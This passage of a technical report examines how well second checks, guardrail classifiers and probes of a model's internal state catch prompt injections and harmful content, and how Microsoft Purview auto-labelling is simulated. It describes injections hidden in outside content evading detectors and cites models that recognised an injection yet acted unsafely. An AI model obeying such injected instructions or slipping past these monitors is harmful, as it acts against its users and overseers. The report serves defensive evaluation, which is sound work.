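Those 6,000 alarms would also cancel the label's main benefit. The original check catches 95 per cent of harmful items and has the same 1 per cent false-alarm rate. If the company removed the skip label and ran the original check on everything, it would get the same number of false alarms and miss 50 harmful items instead of 53. A second check of every skipped item is therefore worthwhile only if it is cheaper to run or raises fewer false alarms than the original.

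Checking a random sample reduces the cost. Let *q* be the fraction of skipped items that the second check examines, and *e* the fraction of harmful items it catches among those. With *s* and *d* as before:

share missed = *s*(1 − *qe*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)

| Skipped items examined | Extra harmful items caught | Total missed | Extra false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 69 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 67.4 | 600 |
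| 50% | 8 | 61 | 3,000 |
| All | 16 | 53 | 6,000 |

Random sampling reduces catches and false alarms in the same proportion, so there are still 375 false alarms per catch. Choosing items by risk can do much better. Suppose that 15 of the 20 mislabelled harmful items come from outside the company, along with only 50,000 of the harmless skipped items. Checking only the outside items catches 12 harmful ones and raises 500 false alarms, about 42 per catch, and total misses fall to 57.

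A random sample is still useful for detecting a large rise in mislabelling. With 20 mislabelled harmful items, a 1 per cent sample has about an 85 per cent chance of catching none, so an empty result is very weak evidence that the labels are accurate. But if an attacker learned to forge the label and put it on 1,000 harmful items, the same sample would catch about eight on average, and almost certainly at least one. The company could then stop trusting the label until it found the cause.

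All these figures assume that the second check catches 80 per cent of mislabelled items specifically, which may be too optimistic. An item often gets the wrong label because a classifier couldn't interpret it, and a second classifier may have the same difficulty. If 12 of the 20 mislabelled items are scanned pages that neither classifier can read, the second check catches about six of the other eight, and total misses fall only to about 63.

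*Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) separates two reasons a guardrail model may return "safe" for a harmful prompt. Either the model never formed an internal representation of the content, or it did and returned "safe" anyway. More safety training can address the second problem but not the first. If two guardrails can't read a format, both will therefore miss harmful content written in it, however well their developers train them to judge what they can read.

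A partial remedy is to treat "could not read" as a separate result from "safe". Microsoft's labelling rules for email allow this, with conditions for attachments that are password-protected, that the service couldn't scan, or that it didn't finish scanning. An attacker can also evade a content classifier, for instance with a harmful memory whose text contains nothing the classifier would flag as an attack.

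### Detectors that read a model's internal state

Some injection detectors examine how the receiving model reacts to a text, so their errors could be less like those of an ordinary text classifier. Gupta and Tembey compared five such signals, including the adapted role probe, on Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B. Each model received 2,000 attacks hidden in outside content and, as controls, 1,000 harmless texts in the same format.

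A separate model classified an attack as successful if the response visibly followed the injected instructions. There were 800 successful attacks on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. Gupta and Tembey then calculated how well each signal separated attacks from harmless text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | What it measures | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
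|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Shift of attention away from the trusted instruction | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | Signs that the model has met an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | How system-like the injected text appears | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-Lens | Attack-related concepts in the hidden states | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
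| PIShield | Difference between clean and injected prompts | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

J-Lens scored 0.519 on successful attacks against Gemma, with a margin of error of 0.032, which is indistinguishable from chance. PIShield had the best overall score on Gemma, 0.935, but on Qwen it only weakly separated successful attacks from harmless text.

Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection produces a strong sign of recognition and is also easy for the model to reject, while a subtler one may produce less recognition and have more influence. A detector can therefore have a high average catch rate and still be weakest on the attacks that the model would obey, so *e* in the arithmetic above should be the catch rate for those attacks.

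A model may also recognise an injection and still respond unsafely. Gupta and Tembey cite a study by Dong and colleagues of 634 cases in which a probe correctly flagged an injection in Qwen3-8B's input. In 47 per cent of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk, but its action did nothing to defend against it. A detector's alarm should therefore go to software that can block the action, not back to the model as advice.

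These results are an early comparison and don't show how a finished product would perform. Gupta and Tembey replaced 53 failed attacks on Qwen and 234 on Gemma with stronger versions that succeeded, so the attacks were not a natural sample. They also adapted several methods from their original designs. Every prompt clearly separated the task from the outside content. They set no alarm threshold, so the scores can't be converted into a catch rate at 1 per cent false alarms. J-Lens as tested needs part of the response, so it can't block a prompt before the model starts to answer.

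A high score can be misleading. In other cited work, one probe scored 0.998, but the length, position or appearance of the text could explain the result. Testing a probe on a dataset not used to train it gives a better indication of how it will perform on a company's own documents.

### Simulating automatic labels before enforcing them

A company can apply the same approach to the rules that create labels. Microsoft's Purview won't let an administrator turn on an automatic labelling policy for stored files and email until the policy has run in simulation at least once. The simulation lists the items the policy would label, without changing them, and can take 12 hours. The administrator reviews the list, adjusts the rules and reruns the simulation as often as necessary.

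Suppose a policy is meant to label files that contain customer account numbers, and the first simulation matches 40,000 files. A reviewer opens 300 at random and finds that 45 contain only product codes in a similar format. At that rate, about 6,000 of the labels would be wrong. The administrator tightens the rule and reruns the simulation, and a new random sample of 300 contains no errors. The error rate is now probably below 1 per cent, since a higher rate would produce a sample of that size with no errors less than 5 per cent of the time.

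This review finds only files the policy labels wrongly, because a sensitive file the rule misses never appears on the list. To find misses, the company can plant test files with known contents and see whether they match. Microsoft recommends creating new documents with sample data to test a custom type of sensitive information. Its content explorer can also show unlabelled files in which Purview has detected sensitive information.

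A simulation also covers only one policy at a time, so it may show a label change that won't happen when a conflicting policy is running too. Simulations are less informative for email, because the policy will apply to future messages and not to those already in mailboxes.

An administrator can set an auto-labeling policy to turn on automatically if nobody edits it for seven days after the simulation. Microsoft's *What stops a service-side auto-labeling rollout from being approved*, a playbook of 3 November 2026, warns that a scheduled date activates a policy even if nobody has reviewed the results. It recommends small simulations that the data's owners review, explicit approval before each policy goes live, and a tested plan for reversing it. It also advises starting with labels that don't encrypt files, so that a wrong label doesn't lock people out. If the administrator misses a prerequisite,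 the policy may run without an error message and label nothing, so a report of zero mislabelled files needs checking.

Microsoft planned to automate part of the review with an AI grader, but has since cancelled the feature. According to a roadmap entry (Microsoft, 2026), the grader would have marked each simulated match as correct or incorrect and explained why the content matched. A grader that knows the policy matched a file might be biased towards agreeing, so a company that builds its own should mix in files that didn't match and hide from the grader which are which.

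How certain a labelling rule needs to be depends on whether anyone will see the label when the software applies it. Microsoft's *Automatically label sensitive assets* allows less certain rules in Office applications, where the author can reject a label, but generally limits unattended labelling to rules with higher certainty, such as those that need several matches in one file. It also advises administrators to monitor how often users override automatic labels. Frequent overrides suggest a bad rule or a need for training, but if overrides are rare, people may agree with the labels or may never have looked at them. Asking the owners of a random sample of files to choose a label without seeing the automatic one would show which explanation is right.
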